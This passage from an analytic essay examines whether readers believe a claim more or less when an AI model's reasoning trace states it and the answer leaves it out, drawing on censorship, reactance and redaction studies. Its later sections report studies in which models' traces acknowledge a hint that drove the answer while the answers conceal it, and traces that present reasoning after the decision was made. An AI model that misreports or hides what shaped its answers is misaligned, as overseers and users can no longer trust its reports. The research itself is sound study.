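The argument may still hold if readers treat the trace as a draft of the answer until the answer appears. The missing sentence would then stand out as something the model wrote but withheld from the user. The omission would make the claim seem overheard, which could produce a withdrawal effect. But this works only for readers who notice the omission, and they may instead make the simpler assumption that the sentence was not good enough to keep.

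The repaired argument also has to account for the doubts that models express in their traces. The graduate students in Walster and Festinger's recording stood by what they were saying, but a model often tries out a claim, doubts it and moves on. A reader who thinks the trace is candid should think the doubt is candid too. For example, a reader who trusts a model's note that 1887 was only the start of construction should believe the 1887 opening date less. In the airline's case, the model noted the rival's lower fare without any doubt and left it out because of a rule, so the same trust should make the reader believe the claim more. Even if readers treat traces as unguarded, then, belief in a dropped claim will rise only when the model seemed to accept the claim before leaving it out.

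### Do users take the trace for the model's real opinion?

Some features of a trace make it sound unguarded. It is often in the first person, it hesitates, and it may refer to "the user" as if that person were absent. *Watching AI Think* describes an experiment in which a chatbot advised 234 people on personal problems. Before the advice, one group saw a "thinking" message that stressed empathy, another saw one that stressed expertise, and a control group saw none. The messages called the participant "the user" and the chatbot "I".

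On a 0-to-100 scale combining trust with feeling understood, the chatbot that stressed expertise averaged 71.62, compared with 61.72 for the control, which had no visible thinking. The chatbot that stressed empathy averaged 65.36, not significantly different from the control. Ratings of competence did not differ significantly between the groups.

The participants' comments are more informative about candour. One wrote that the chatbot seemed to be "deliberating my circumstances". Another said that its thoughts confirmed that it was using sources it considered reliable. Neither impression had much basis. The researchers had asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for a sentence or two about the chatbot's values and intentions, and they used the same prompt for the advice in all three groups. The thinking was closer to a mission statement than to a record of how the chatbot reached its advice.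 Some people still took it as showing the chatbot's actual reasoning, but one participant who saw the message about empathy said that the chatbot's attempt to connect "felt fake".

One participant's comment describes something fairly close to a dropped claim. The participant liked the basic advice but found it shallow, because the model's thinking had suggested that a more empathetic and personal answer was coming. The answer lacked a tone rather than a fact, so the comment can't show whether people would believe a fact more if it were left out. It does show that a reader can notice that something in the thinking is missing from the answer and simply think the answer is poor, without suspecting that the model is hiding anything.

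*Position* (2025) argues against treating a model's intermediate text as "thinking". It says this habit creates false trust and that people should not judge a solution by how convincing the text seems to them. Belief in a dropped claim depends on how readers take the text, whether or not it reports what really drives the answer. *Position* bases its argument on how models work rather than on tests of readers.

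No published study appears to have asked users directly whether they take a trace for the model's real opinion. Researchers could easily do this by showing people a trace in which the model accepts a claim, followed by an answer without it, and asking what the model "really" concluded. They could tell half the participants beforehand that the trace is a summary written for users, and the other half that it is the model's working notes. If leaving the claim out of the answer increased belief in it more among people who thought they were reading private notes, that would be good evidence that overhearing plays a part.

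## Reactance against censorship

A user who watches DeepSeek's app erase an answer may well be annoyed, and may side with the erased text partly for that reason. Psychologists would call this reactance. In the 1970s, experimenters tested it by banning a speech and then asking students whether they agreed with the speaker. These experiments are much closer to an AI model leaving out a claim than experiments with scarce cookies are.

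### Brehm's theory

The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory in 1966. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tread on Me*, describe it as a sequence:

1. A person believes they are free to do something or to hold some opinion. They have to know about the freedom and feel able to use it.
2. Somebody limits that freedom or removes it.
3. The person feels reactance, which is a motive to get the freedom back.
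4. The person acts on the motive.

People can act on reactance in several ways. They may do the forbidden thing, as underage American college students did when they drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21. They may encourage others to do it, or become hostile toward whoever threatened their freedom. The forbidden thing also tends to become more attractive.

Most of these responses don't involve belief. Someone angry at DeepSeek can regain their freedom by asking again, searching elsewhere or posting a screenshot. Reactance makes a claim more credible only if the person feels that their freedom to hold a view is threatened and asserts that freedom by adopting the view.

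More severe threats to a freedom produce stronger reactance. Brehm also expected reactance to be stronger when nothing else could meet the same need, although few studies have tested this. If he was right, a user who can find the deleted facts with an ordinary search should feel less reactance than one who can't. But people who think they can't get the freedom back may give up. People can also feel reactance on behalf of somebody else, so a screenshot of a vanishing answer might cause it in readers who never used the app.

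Reactance starts when people lose a freedom they thought they had, so the theory doesn't apply to most dropped claims. When a model considers 1887 as the Eiffel Tower's opening date and then answers 1889, the user loses no freedom, because they never expected to be given the wrong date. Deleting a reply that a user is halfway through reading does take away a freedom, because the user knew they could read it.

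### Balance theory

A rival explanation is Fritz Heider's balance theory (1958), in which people prefer their likes and dislikes to be consistent. For example, two people who discover that they share an enemy should like each other more (Aronson and Cope, 1968, *My enemy's enemy is my friend*). Censoring a view shows that the censor opposes it, so people should become more favourable to the view if they dislike the censor and less favourable if they like the censor.

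The rule can be written with plus and minus signs. Let L be +1 if a person likes the censor and −1 if not. Let C be the censor's attitude to the banned view and A the person's own. The three are in balance when

L × C × A = +1

A censor opposes the view they ban, so C = −1 and A = −L. The more a person dislikes the censor, the more favorable their attitude to the banned view should become.

Reactance theory and balance theory both predict that people will move towards a view when a censor they dislike bans it. If they like the censor, reactance theory still predicts a move towards the view, but balance theory predicts a move away from it.

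### The dean and the overruled censor

Worchel and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in the introduction to their 1975 paper. In one, from 1971, Ashmore, Ramchandra and Jones told students that they had been due to hear a speech taking a certain position but that the dean had censored it. These students agreed with the position more than a control group did, whether or not they were already inclined to agree with it. The researchers argued that this happened because the ban threatened the students' freedom to hold the position.

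The experiment had two weaknesses. The control group only gave an opinion and never expected a speech, so expecting one might account for some of the difference. Also, if the students disliked the dean, balance theory would predict the same result.

In 1973, Worchel and Arnold dealt with the second problem by varying the censor. Some students learned that a group they liked had censored the speech, and others learned that a group they disliked had done so. The students had started out neutral on the topic. Censorship by either group made them want to hear the speech more and favour its position more, as reactance theory predicts.

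In other versions, the experimenter announced that he would overrule the censor and play the speech anyway. This should have restored the students' freedom and left them nothing to react against, but they still knew what the censor thought. Compared with students who had heard nothing about censorship, those told of a disliked censor agreed more with the speech and wanted to hear it more, while those told of a liked censor agreed significantly less and wanted to hear it less.

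| Censor | Did the ban stand? | Reactance predicts | Balance predicts | Students' attitudes moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked | Yes | Towards the speech | Away from it | Towards it |
| Disliked | Yes | Towards the speech | Towards it | Towards it |
| Liked | No, overruled | No change | Away from it | Away from it |
| Disliked | No, overruled | No change | Towards it | Towards it |

Neither theory fits all four rows. Worchel and Arnold concluded that censorship triggers both processes, and that reactance outweighs the other while the ban lasts.

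### Police on campus

The 1975 experiment tested whether reactance is always the stronger effect while a ban is in force. The subjects, 194 psychology students at the University of North Carolina, took part in groups of three to five. One taped speech was for keeping police off campus, which students there generally opposed, and the other was for mixed dormitories, which they generally favored.

Some of the students who learned that they could not hear the tape heard that the campus YM-YWCA, a Christian association students liked, had objected. Others heard that the John Birch Society, a far-right organisation they disliked, had objected. To make the censor look like an expert, half the students also heard that the group had just completed a two-year study of the subject and wanted the speech kept back until it had analysed the results. This partly worked. On a scale from 1 (very expert)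 to 21 (not expert), the average rating was 10.42 with the study and 14.74 without it.

A second experimenter, who did not know which version each group had heard, then collected the students' opinions. In the table, 1 means full agreement with the speech and 21 means full disagreement.

| Censor | Police speech | Dormitory speech |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 16.44 | 7.21 |
| Liked, expert | 17.52 | 5.00 |
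| Liked, not expert | 12.42 | 4.86 |
| Disliked, expert | 10.95 | 5.42 |
| Disliked, not expert | 11.50 | 4.99 |

In seven of the eight censored conditions, students agreed with the speech more than the controls did and also wanted to hear the tape more. The exception was the police speech with a liked, expert censor. Students in that condition agreed slightly less on average than the controls, though not significantly so, and wanted to hear the tape less. Overcoming reactance seems to have required that students like the censor, have some sign that the censor knew the subject, and already disagree with the speech.

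The midpoint of the scale is 11, so even the bans with the largest effect only moved students from clearly disagreeing that police should stay off campus to being roughly neutral.

It is unclear why the expert censor had a different effect. The story about the study presented the YM-YWCA as an expert, but it also included a reason for the ban and made the ban temporary. Worchel and colleagues doubted that the reason mattered, because students did not rate the liked expert's reason as any better than the liked non-expert's. They also suggested that censors waste their effort when they try to justify a ban. One rating is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since the only censor who avoided a backlash had given a reason.

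### What the overruled censor predicts for traces

The experimenter told the 1975 students the speaker's position in a sentence, but they never heard the arguments for it. Someone who reads a model's reasoning trace has seen the claim and often the reasons for it. If the trace is still open on the screen, the reader is still free to read it. The main result of these experiments, that a ban moves people towards the banned view whoever imposes it, therefore doesn't carry over to an ordinary case of a model leaving a claim out of its answer.

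The 1973 case in which the censor was overruled is a better match, because there too someone had tried to withhold a message that people were going to get anyway. If people who read traces react as those students did, reactance should disappear and their attitudes should depend on what they think of whoever left the claim out. Users who trust the developer should believe a dropped claim less, and those who distrust the developer should believe it more.

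The effect on the average user would then depend on how many of each there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that omission lowers belief by 6 points among the 70% of users who trust the developer and raises it by 6 points among the 30% who don't:

average withdrawal effect = (0.3 × 6) − (0.7 × 6) = −2.4

If omission made half the participants believe the claim more and the other half believe it less by the same amount, the average change would be zero, and an experimenter who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that omission has no effect. Researchers would need to ask participants about trust before showing them the trace, because censoring can make people like the censor less. Students who heard that the YM-YWCA had censored a speech gave it an average rating of 4.21 on a scale from 1 (like) to 10 (dislike), compared with 3.27 among students who had not heard of any ban.

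When a service deletes a reply partway through, the user has read the start, but the rest is as inaccessible as the banned tape. Some reactance should therefore remain, and even a user who trusts the company might come to agree more with the deleted text. The reactance should fade if the user can get the answer by asking again, which was often possible with the Chinese services that Ablove and colleagues tested.

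There are reasons to be cautious about the prediction. The 1973 students were told outright that a named group opposed the speech, whereas a reader of a trace has to notice the omission, decide that somebody was responsible and take it as a sign of opposition. Some omissions, such as cutting a remark about the charm of Paris, don't signal opposition. Liking a campus group also differs from trusting a company to get facts right. A user who believes a claim less because a reliable developer's model dropped it may be reasonably treating the omission as evidence against the claim, which Heider's theory isn't needed to explain.

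The prediction for distrustful users has another problem, which is that the speaker and the censor in the experiments were different people, so students could side with the speaker. With a chatbot, one company is usually behind both, and distrust of the company can make users doubt the claim too. Omission should make the claim more believable only if the user separates the two, for instance by imagining an honest model censored by its company. That is easy to imagine when a filter deletes a finished reply, but much harder when the model itself leaves out a sentence that appeared in its reasoning trace.

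The airline's chatbot differs again because the censor is the airline. A loyal customer who sees a rival's lower fare in the trace, and then an answer that omits it, seems unlikely to doubt the fare, though balance theory implies that they would. Even loyal customers can see why an airline wouldn't advertise a competitor, and a fare is easy to check. How much people like the censor probably matters more for opinions, such as whether police belong on campus.

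### Arguments people had already met

A few studies looked at people who knew something about the suppressed message. *The role of censorship in minority influence* (Clark, 1994) examined what happens when a minority argues persuasively against a majority and part of its message is then censored. Censoring a third of the message did not significantly change the minority's influence, but censoring two-thirds increased it. The minority was most influential when it was also stopped from arguing further.

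Clark attributed this to reactance. If the result carries over to chatbots, deleting most of a reply should provoke people more than leaving out a sentence. The effect was largest when the minority could say nothing more, which resembles a chatbot deleting its answer and then refusing to discuss the subject.

People may also side with someone who is being suppressed, even when they lose no freedom themselves. *No guts, no glory* (Baron, 2006) gave participants the transcript of a jury's discussion in which four jurors argued for conviction and two for acquittal. The two were more persuasive when the others harassed them, in some cases only when their arguments were weak, which suggests that readers were giving them credit for courage. The participants could read everything, so reactance over lost access can't explain the result. A chatbot's user might feel similar sympathy for a model that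 seems to be blurting out the truth before somebody silences it, but would see no courage to admire in a model that calmly leaves out a claim by choice.

The closest this literature comes to studying a factual belief is a survey about laundry detergent. Dade County in Florida, which includes Miami, banned detergents containing phosphates in 1972, and some residents hoarded them or smuggled them in from neighbouring counties. *Counterfinality* recounts a survey by Mazis, who found that people in Miami rated phosphate detergents as better at cleaning clothes than did people in Tampa, which had no ban. Many of the Miami residents must have used these detergents for years, so the ban apparently changed their opinion of a product they already knew.

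Mazis attributed this to reactance. But people were not randomly assigned to the two cities, and Miami residents who had switched to the permitted substitutes may have found that they cleaned less well. Similarly, a chatbot user might see a claim disappear, read the bland text that replaces it and think more highly of the original.

### What later research adds

The 1970s experiments are weak evidence about chatbots. The subjects were American students giving opinions on campus politics, and no modern replication seems to exist. The 1975 paper had 194 participants, but its analysis rightly counted each group of three to five as a single observation, which left six observations for each kind of censorship. The main contrast is still unlikely to be due to chance. With the police speech, the averages for the liked expert and the liked non-expert were 5.1 points apart, about three times the typical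 spread between groups in the same condition.

A bigger difficulty is that the experimenters never measured reactance. Brehm thought it couldn't be measured, so researchers inferred it from the changes in attitude it was supposed to explain. But students could also have changed their attitudes because they reasoned that a speech worth banning must have a point. Researchers have regularly measured reactance itself only since about 2005, usually as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts.

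Early tests did not always support reactance theory. *The effect of implied threats to behavioural freedoms*, a master's thesis at Memorial University of Newfoundland, used a method that Sensenig and Brehm introduced in 1968. Its main analysis did not find the expected shift in attitudes away from a threatening message.

Modern research on reactance mostly studies health messages that tell people what to do. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 33 studies and found that language threatening people's freedom increased reactance modestly, with a correlation of 0.20. It increased anger by a similar amount (0.21), and anger had a correlation of −0.23 with persuasion. If anger were the only link between the language and persuasion, the effect would be about 0.21 × −0.23 = −0.05, which is very small. However, these studies are about resistance to being told what to do, and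 people could respond differently to a censored message.

People can feel reactance without changing their minds. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* found that telling people about the scientific consensus on vaccination increased their reactance, but it found no evidence that reactance was related to changes in their attitudes to vaccines. So a user who is angry that a model left out a claim doesn't necessarily believe the claim more. People with high trust in scientists felt less reactance, which fits the idea that trust in the source affects how people react.

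Giving a good reason for a restriction may not calm people either. *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* measured reactance in 57 people split into three groups. Reactance averaged 3.84 after an illegitimate restriction, 3.78 after a legitimate one and 2.19 with no restriction. This supports Worchel and colleagues' suspicion that justifying a ban does little good, at least for how people feel, which may differ from what they believe about the restricted thing.

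Reactance to censorship also seems to vary with people's past experience of it. Ng, Kermani and Lalonde (2015), in *Cultural Differences in Psychological Reactance*, showed 294 Canadian students a passage in favour of censoring social media, attributed to either the Canadian government or a first-year student. Iranian Canadians reacted more strongly when it was attributed to the government, averaging 4.95 out of 7, compared with 4.32 for the student. Among Canadians of European or East Asian background, the supposed author made no significant difference. The Iranian Canadians were more likely to have experienced censorship, directly or through people they knew, and this partly accounted for their stronger reaction to the passage attributed to the government.

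By that reasoning, people who have lived with censorship should be the most provoked when a chatbot deletes its answer. Worchel and colleagues had suggested nearly the opposite. The YM-YWCA lost popularity when it censored a speech, but the John Birch Society did not, perhaps because students already expected it to censor. If surprise is what angers people, users who had thought the chatbot was open with them should resent a deletion most.

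## Inferring truth from removal

People can infer that a claim is true because it was removed, without feeling any of the anger that drives reactance. A calm reader might reason that nobody bothers to remove nonsense, and so treat the removal as evidence for the claim. The strength of that evidence depends on what else gets removed.

### How much a removal should change belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 and 80% is odds of 4. For a dropped claim:

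posterior odds = prior odds × P(dropped if true) ÷ P(dropped if false)

The prior odds are the reader's view after reading the trace but before seeing the answer, and the posterior odds are their view after noticing that the answer leaves the claim out. If the ratio of the two probabilities is above 1, the omission should raise belief, which would justify a positive withdrawal effect. If the ratio is below 1, the omission should lower belief, and if it is exactly 1, belief should not change.

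Take two invented models. One checks its work, and drops 80% of the false claims in its trace and 10% of the true ones. The other avoids a taboo subject, and drops 70% of the true claims about it and only 20% of the false ones, because the true ones tend to be more embarrassing. A reader who starts from even odds should conclude:

checking model: 1 × 0.10 ÷ 0.80 = 0.125, a probability of 0.125 ÷ 1.125 = 11%

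avoiding model: 1 × 0.70 ÷ 0.20 = 3.5, a probability of 3.5 ÷ 4.5 = 78%

The avoiding model drops true claims more often than false ones, while the checking model drops false claims more often. Both drop some true claims, so finding that a model does this isn't enough to tell which kind it is.

How strongly a reader should believe a rumour after an omission also depends on how likely they thought it was before. If they thought it only 10% likely, the avoiding model's omission should raise that to 28%, so the omission can be decent evidence for a rumour that is still probably false.

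Readers rarely know which kind of model they are dealing with. Suppose that a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is avoiding the subject and a 90% chance that it is checking its work:

P(dropped if true) = 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.16

P(dropped if false) = 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74

Starting from even odds, a reader who suspects the model is avoiding the subject should now give the claim an 18% chance of being true, compared with 11% for a reader with no suspicions. With these numbers, the omission should raise belief only if the reader already puts the chance that the model is avoiding the subject above 58%.

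Models leave out many claims because they are unnecessary or off topic, not because they failed a check or the model was evading them. For example, a model that keeps its answers short might drop 90% of false claims and 80% of true ones. A reader who thought a claim was 50% likely to be true should then lower that only to 47% after seeing it left out. Similarly, if an answer about the capital of France doesn't mention that Paris is charming, that is no reason to think Paris is less charming.

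### Black boxes that hid nothing

People seem to draw conclusions from removals, at least when a government does the removing. Nyhan and colleagues studied redactions, the black boxes that officials put over parts of a document before releasing it. They used the case of TWA Flight 800, which exploded soon after leaving New York on 17 July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had ignited. According to a conspiracy theory, a US Navy missile hit the plane by accident and the government covered it up.

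In spring 2014, 2,524 people recruited on Mechanical Turk read a paragraph that presented both accounts. The control group then read recipes from a 1930s cookbook. The other two groups read three government documents supporting the official account: a radio transcript, a summary of radar evidence and the conclusion of the accident report. For one of these groups, the researchers had added black boxes over blank space, so that the documents seemed to hide something even though both groups could read the same words.

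Everyone then judged five statements, such as that a missile had shot the plane down or that the government was hiding the true cause. The researchers averaged each person's answers on a scale from 1 to 6, where higher numbers mean stronger belief in a conspiracy, and counted people above the midpoint as believers.

The boxes raised average belief from 2.32 to 2.52, a small but statistically significant effect (0.15 standard deviations). The share of adherents was 24% with the boxes and 18% without.

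Redaction boxes still raised belief when people were given a reason for them. Nyhan and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2015 with 2,515 new participants, to test whether people had been suspicious only because nobody had told them why the text was missing. This time, the group that saw the boxes also read that the government had made the redactions to protect aviation safety and national security.

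| | Recipes (control) | Documents without boxes | Documents with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, no reason given: average belief | 2.60 | 2.32 | 2.52 |
| 2014, no reason given: adherents | 26% | 18% | 24% |
| 2015, reason given: average belief | 2.64 | 2.35 | 2.50 |
| 2015, reason given: adherents | 29% | 20% | 24% |

The effect was slightly smaller in 2015, but the two experiments had different participants and ran more than a year apart, so the reason may not have caused the difference.

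It would be easy to read these results as showing that redactions create conspiracy theorists. The comparison with the control group tells against that:

2014: documents −0.28, boxes +0.20, total −0.08

2015: documents −0.29, boxes +0.15, total −0.14

The documents made people more sceptical of the missile conspiracy theory, but the redaction boxes cancelled about 70% of that effect in 2014 and about half of it in 2015. The redacted documents never raised belief above the level of the control group, which read about pastry. They significantly reduced belief in 2015, while their net effect in 2014 was too small to distinguish from zero.

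Nyhan and colleagues predicted that readers would infer from the boxes that the government had something to hide. They didn't measure that reasoning directly, but the answers fit it. In 2014 the boxes raised belief in a cover-up by 0.27 points and belief in the missile by 0.23, and lowered belief in a mechanical failure by 0.16. In 2015 the figures were 0.18, 0.15 and 0.09, and the last was not significant. So people seem to have changed their minds somewhat more about the government's honesty than about what happened to the plane. That is sensible, because a redaction is primarily evidence about whoever made it.

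The researchers had also expected people prone to conspiracy theories to react most strongly to the boxes. They found no consistent difference in either experiment, so suspicion of redactions is not confined to people who already think that a small secretive group runs the world. The boxes did not discourage people from reading either. In 2014, the two groups spent almost the same time on the documents, 285 seconds with boxes and 287 without.

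Participants never found out what the boxes supposedly covered, whereas a reader of a reasoning trace has seen the claim that the answer leaves out. The closest match to the boxes in an AI product is the notice in Anthropic's app that the rest of Claude's thinking is not available. If people react to that notice as they did to the boxes, they will give somewhat less weight to the reasoning they can still see, and so perhaps to the answer. Nyhan and colleagues expected real redactions, which hide actual text, to have larger effects than their fake ones. A dropped claim could have a larger or smaller effect, because it gives a suspicious reader something definite to believe but may also look too dull or too obviously mistaken for anyone to want to hide.

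### Censored by the state or deleted by the sender

When a post disappears from a Chinese website, readers have to guess whether the authorities or the author removed it. Wong and Liang (2021) ran an online survey experiment in China and found that people considered a piece of news more credible when they believed the state had censored it. People who were aware of censorship were also less willing to turn to the government for help. Wong and Liang argue that censoring news of a problem signals that the government can't solve it.

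Wong and Liang's study is closer to the question of dropped claims than the experiments on banned speeches were. But a model that drops its own claim resembles an author deleting a post more than a state censoring one, and Wong and Liang used "Deleted by Sender" as their baseline. Censored news therefore seems to have been more credible than news that people thought its sender had deleted. If readers of a trace think of the model as the sender, they have no reason to give a dropped claim that extra credibility.

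The comparison doesn't show whether readers believe a post less when its sender deletes it. Suppose readers would rate the credibility of an untouched post at 50 out of 100 and a censored post at 60. They might rate a post deleted by its sender at 40 or at 55. The censored post would be rated higher in both cases, but the sender's deletion would have lowered belief only if the rating were 40.

The direction of causation is also in some doubt. The respondents themselves seem to have chosen the explanation they found most likely, and someone who already found a story convincing and damaging to officials would naturally suspect the state of removing it.

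The same problem affects *Censorship Can be Counterproductive* (2020), a preprint based on statistical regressions and interviews. It reports that people in China were more likely to believe a political rumour if they thought the government was likely to censor it. That could be inference from removal, or people could expect the government to censor rumours that they already believe. The preprint also found that censorship could have the opposite effect in a public crisis, increasing people's trust in state media over foreign news even though they knew that the government controlled the state media. This may be because people expect a government in a crisis to delete dangerous falsehoods as well as awkward facts. In the formula, that would raise P(dropped if false) and make a deletion weaker evidence that the claim is true.

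Chinese readers have some grounds for suspicion. *When “Fake News” Becomes Real* (Wang and Huang, 2020) points out that news that governments deny often turns out to be true. Its examples include Li Wenliang, a doctor whom the authorities reprimanded for spreading rumours after he warned of a SARS-like disease at the start of the Covid-19 outbreak. A few months later, they officially recognised him as a martyr. But cases like this are a poor basis for estimating how much more likely censors are to suppress a true claim than a false one. They show that censors suppress true claims, but because nobody honours a person whose deleted rumour was wrong, they don't show how often censors suppress false ones.

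News organisations sometimes withdraw their own claims, which makes them a better comparison for a model than a censor is. In *The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023), people saw simulated Twitter feeds in which media outlets retracted false reports. The retractions made people's beliefs more accurate but reduced their trust in the outlets. So people generally accept that a claim was wrong when its source openly retracts it. Models, however, usually leave claims out without comment.

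### How often models drop true claims

A researcher could measure both terms of the ratio for an AI model by listing the claims in its traces, checking which are true, and counting how many true and false claims reach the answer. Nobody appears to have published such a count, but several studies report parts of it. For one common type of claim, they all suggest a ratio far below 1.

That type is a candidate answer to a question with a single right answer, such as the year the Eiffel Tower opened. A dropped candidate can be right only if the final answer is wrong, so the model's accuracy limits how often that can happen. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, one of them on graduate-level science. The weakest model got 67.7% right and the best 90.9%, so the right answer was among the rejected options at most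 32.3% of the time for the weakest and 9.1% for the best. Models are probably less accurate on questions where they visibly hesitate, since those tend to be harder. Even so, a reader who picked the dropped option over the final answer would usually be wrong.

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) looked directly at how often a model abandons a right answer. The researchers elicited answers from a small model at checkpoints during its reasoning and compared them with its final answer. In 100 of 2,936 reasoning chains (3.4%), the model had the right answer early and finished with a wrong one. Other ways of defining the final answer gave rates between 1% and 4%. The rate among chains that did have the right answer early must be at least as high, since the 2,936 may include some that never had it. But suppose that the model drops 3.4% of true candidates and only half of false ones.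 The ratio is then 0.034 ÷ 0.5 = 0.07, and a claim that started at even odds falls to about 6%. (The early answers were also ones that the researchers drew out of the model, so a person reading the trace would not necessarily have seen them.)

In a test from the same paper, the researchers took 90 points where the model had the right answer and added a sentence to its reasoning in which it appeared to notice an earlier error and correct its answer to a wrong one. When they made the model answer immediately afterwards, 64.4% of its answers matched the wrong one and 32.2% were correct. They concluded that the model should be left to keep reasoning at such a point. Someone reading the trace could easily go wrong, because they would see the model apparently accept an answer that should have been dropped.

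*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which tested older models on puzzles, shows that when a claim appears in a model's reasoning is a poor guide to whether it is true. On easy puzzles, the models often found the right solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones. On moderately difficult puzzles, they explored wrong solutions first and mostly reached the right one later. A reader who assumes that a model's first thoughts are the honest ones would therefore do well on easy puzzles but badly on moderately difficult ones. On the hardest puzzles, the models found no correct solution, so the solutions left out of the answer were no more likely to be right than the one it gave.

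A model can also drop a false claim without visibly rejecting it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers corrupted models' reasoning and found that the final answer could be right even when the thinking ended up wrong. The models may have ignored the corrupted reasoning and solved the problem from scratch. To test this, the researchers removed the question in one version, leaving only the corrupted reasoning, and in another prompted the models to refer back to that reasoning in their answers. The models still gave right answers in both versions, especially the larger ones.

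In these cases, the trace reaches a false conclusion and the answer gives a different one without explaining the change. To a suspicious reader, this would look just like concealment. But a capable model may correct itself between the trace and the answer, so for problems it can solve, the fact that it seemed to accept a claim in the trace is a weaker reason to believe that claim.

### Rules that remove true and false alike

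When a rule removes the claim, the ratio is often 1 or lower, though it is above 1 for the invented model that avoids a taboo subject.

The airline chatbot's instructions not to discuss competitors would have kept the rival's lower fare out of the answer whether or not the chatbot was right about it. P(dropped if true) and P(dropped if false) are therefore equal, their ratio is 1, and the omission should not change how strongly the customer believes in the cheaper fare. Learning about the rule still helps the customer, who might otherwise have taken the omission as a sign that the chatbot had checked the fare and found it wrong.

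Similarly, if a word-based filter deletes every reply that mentions a forbidden subject, the deletions reveal which subjects are forbidden but not which replies were accurate. Qwen's filter removed a reply that named Xi Jinping as China's leader, and it would presumably also have removed one that got a fact about him wrong.

The invented model dropped 70% of true claims and 20% of false ones because the true ones were more often embarrassing. The omission is therefore evidence of truth for a reader who knows only that the model dropped a claim. A reader of the trace has seen the claim and can already tell that it is embarrassing. The model may well drop true and false embarrassing claims at the same rate, in which case the omission gives this reader no further evidence that the claim is true.

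This applies to the answers DeepSeek deletes. A user who sees the words "mass detention" vanish can predict from the words alone that a Chinese filter would delete them, so the deletion adds little to the good reasons the user has to believe the camps exist.

A removal is evidence for a claim when whoever ordered it knows more than the reader and is more likely to order it if the claim is true. For example, a carmaker might tell its chatbot never to discuss the brakes of one model. The company knows how often those brakes fail, and a fault would give it a strong motive for the rule. A false rumour about the brakes would also give it a motive, so the rule is far from proof. If the company would write such a rule in 60% of cases where there is a fault and 15% of cases where there is only a rumour, the rule is four times as likely with a fault, and a customer who thought a fault 20% likely should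 now think it 50% likely. A general instruction to avoid all safety questions would be much weaker evidence because it doesn't single out the brakes.

### Whether the trace shows why a claim was dropped

Because the cause of an omission matters so much, readers would like to find it in the trace. Sometimes it seems to be there, as when a model notes that construction of the Eiffel Tower only began in 1887. Researchers ask whether such text is faithful, which *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines as reflecting the information that the model relied on to reach its answer. The paper proposes testing this by changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes as expected.

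A version of this test shows that a reasoning trace can influence a model's answer and isn't only an explanation added afterward. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted made-up snippets into the reasoning of three models, which processed the snippets as if they had written them. Across 45,000 samples, the snippets reliably changed the answers.

Parts of a reasoning trace may not show how the model reached its answer, however. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when nine open-weight models internally settled on an answer with when that answer appeared in their traces. The two often differed, most commonly because the trace continued reasoning after the model had settled. A passage that seems to weigh a claim and reject it might therefore come after the decision. The claim may still be false, but the stated reason may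 not be why the model left it out.

The clearest evidence that answers leave out true claims comes from experiments with hints. Young added a hint pointing to a wrong option to each multiple-choice question. Some hints said that a Stanford professor favoured that option, and others contained what looked like the answer key. In 10,276 cases the model switched from its original answer to the one in the hint. Young then searched the reasoning traces and the answers for words referring to the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". On average, about 87.5% of traces contained such words, but only about 28.6% of answers did.

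| Model | Traces that mention the hint | Answers that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |

In these cases the suspicious reader is right, because the answer presented a wrong option as correct and left out the fact that a hint had pointed to it.

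Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. Brevity may explain part of the gap. The models were prompted to select exactly one answer, and a reply that is little more than a letter won't mention a professor. The big differences between models could partly reflect differences in answer length.

A keyword count also overstates how often traces reveal a hint's influence, because a trace can refer to a hint without showing that it affected the answer. When Young had another AI model judge whether each trace showed that the answer depended on the hint, the figure fell to 69.7%. It was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% for hints presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, whereas Chen and colleagues had earlier reported 39%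 for the same model. Young attributes the difference partly to using more explicit hints.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) breaks down a similar set of 10,506 cases from 12 open-weight models. Only the trace acknowledged the hint in 55.4% of cases, only the answer did in 0.5%, and neither did in 11.8%, which leaves 32.3% in which both did. So when the trace acknowledged the hint, the answer left it out 63% of the time (55.4 ÷ (55.4 + 32.3)).

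This is a rough estimate of P(dropped if true) for claims about what influenced the model, and it is far higher than the 3.4% for right answers. No study gives the matching rate for false claims, but it can't exceed 100%, so the ratio of the true-claim rate to the false-claim rate is at least 0.63. A reader who starts at even odds should therefore still give a dropped claim at least a 39% chance of being true. If a trace mentions an answer key and the answer then explains the choice purely in terms of chemistry, the omission is very weak evidence that there was no key. The reader has good reason to doubt the explanation, and should check the chemistry too.

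## Repetition and ease of reading

Working out why a model dropped a claim takes effort, and most readers of a trace probably never try. Just reading the claim may still make them believe it more. People tend to rate familiar statements as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

### Why familiar statements seem true

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first reported the effect in 1977. In their experiment, as described in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026), college students rated the truth of 60 statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. The statements included a true one, that lithium is the lightest metal, and a false one, that the capybara is the largest marsupial (it is a rodent). The students rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, whether the statements were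 true or false.

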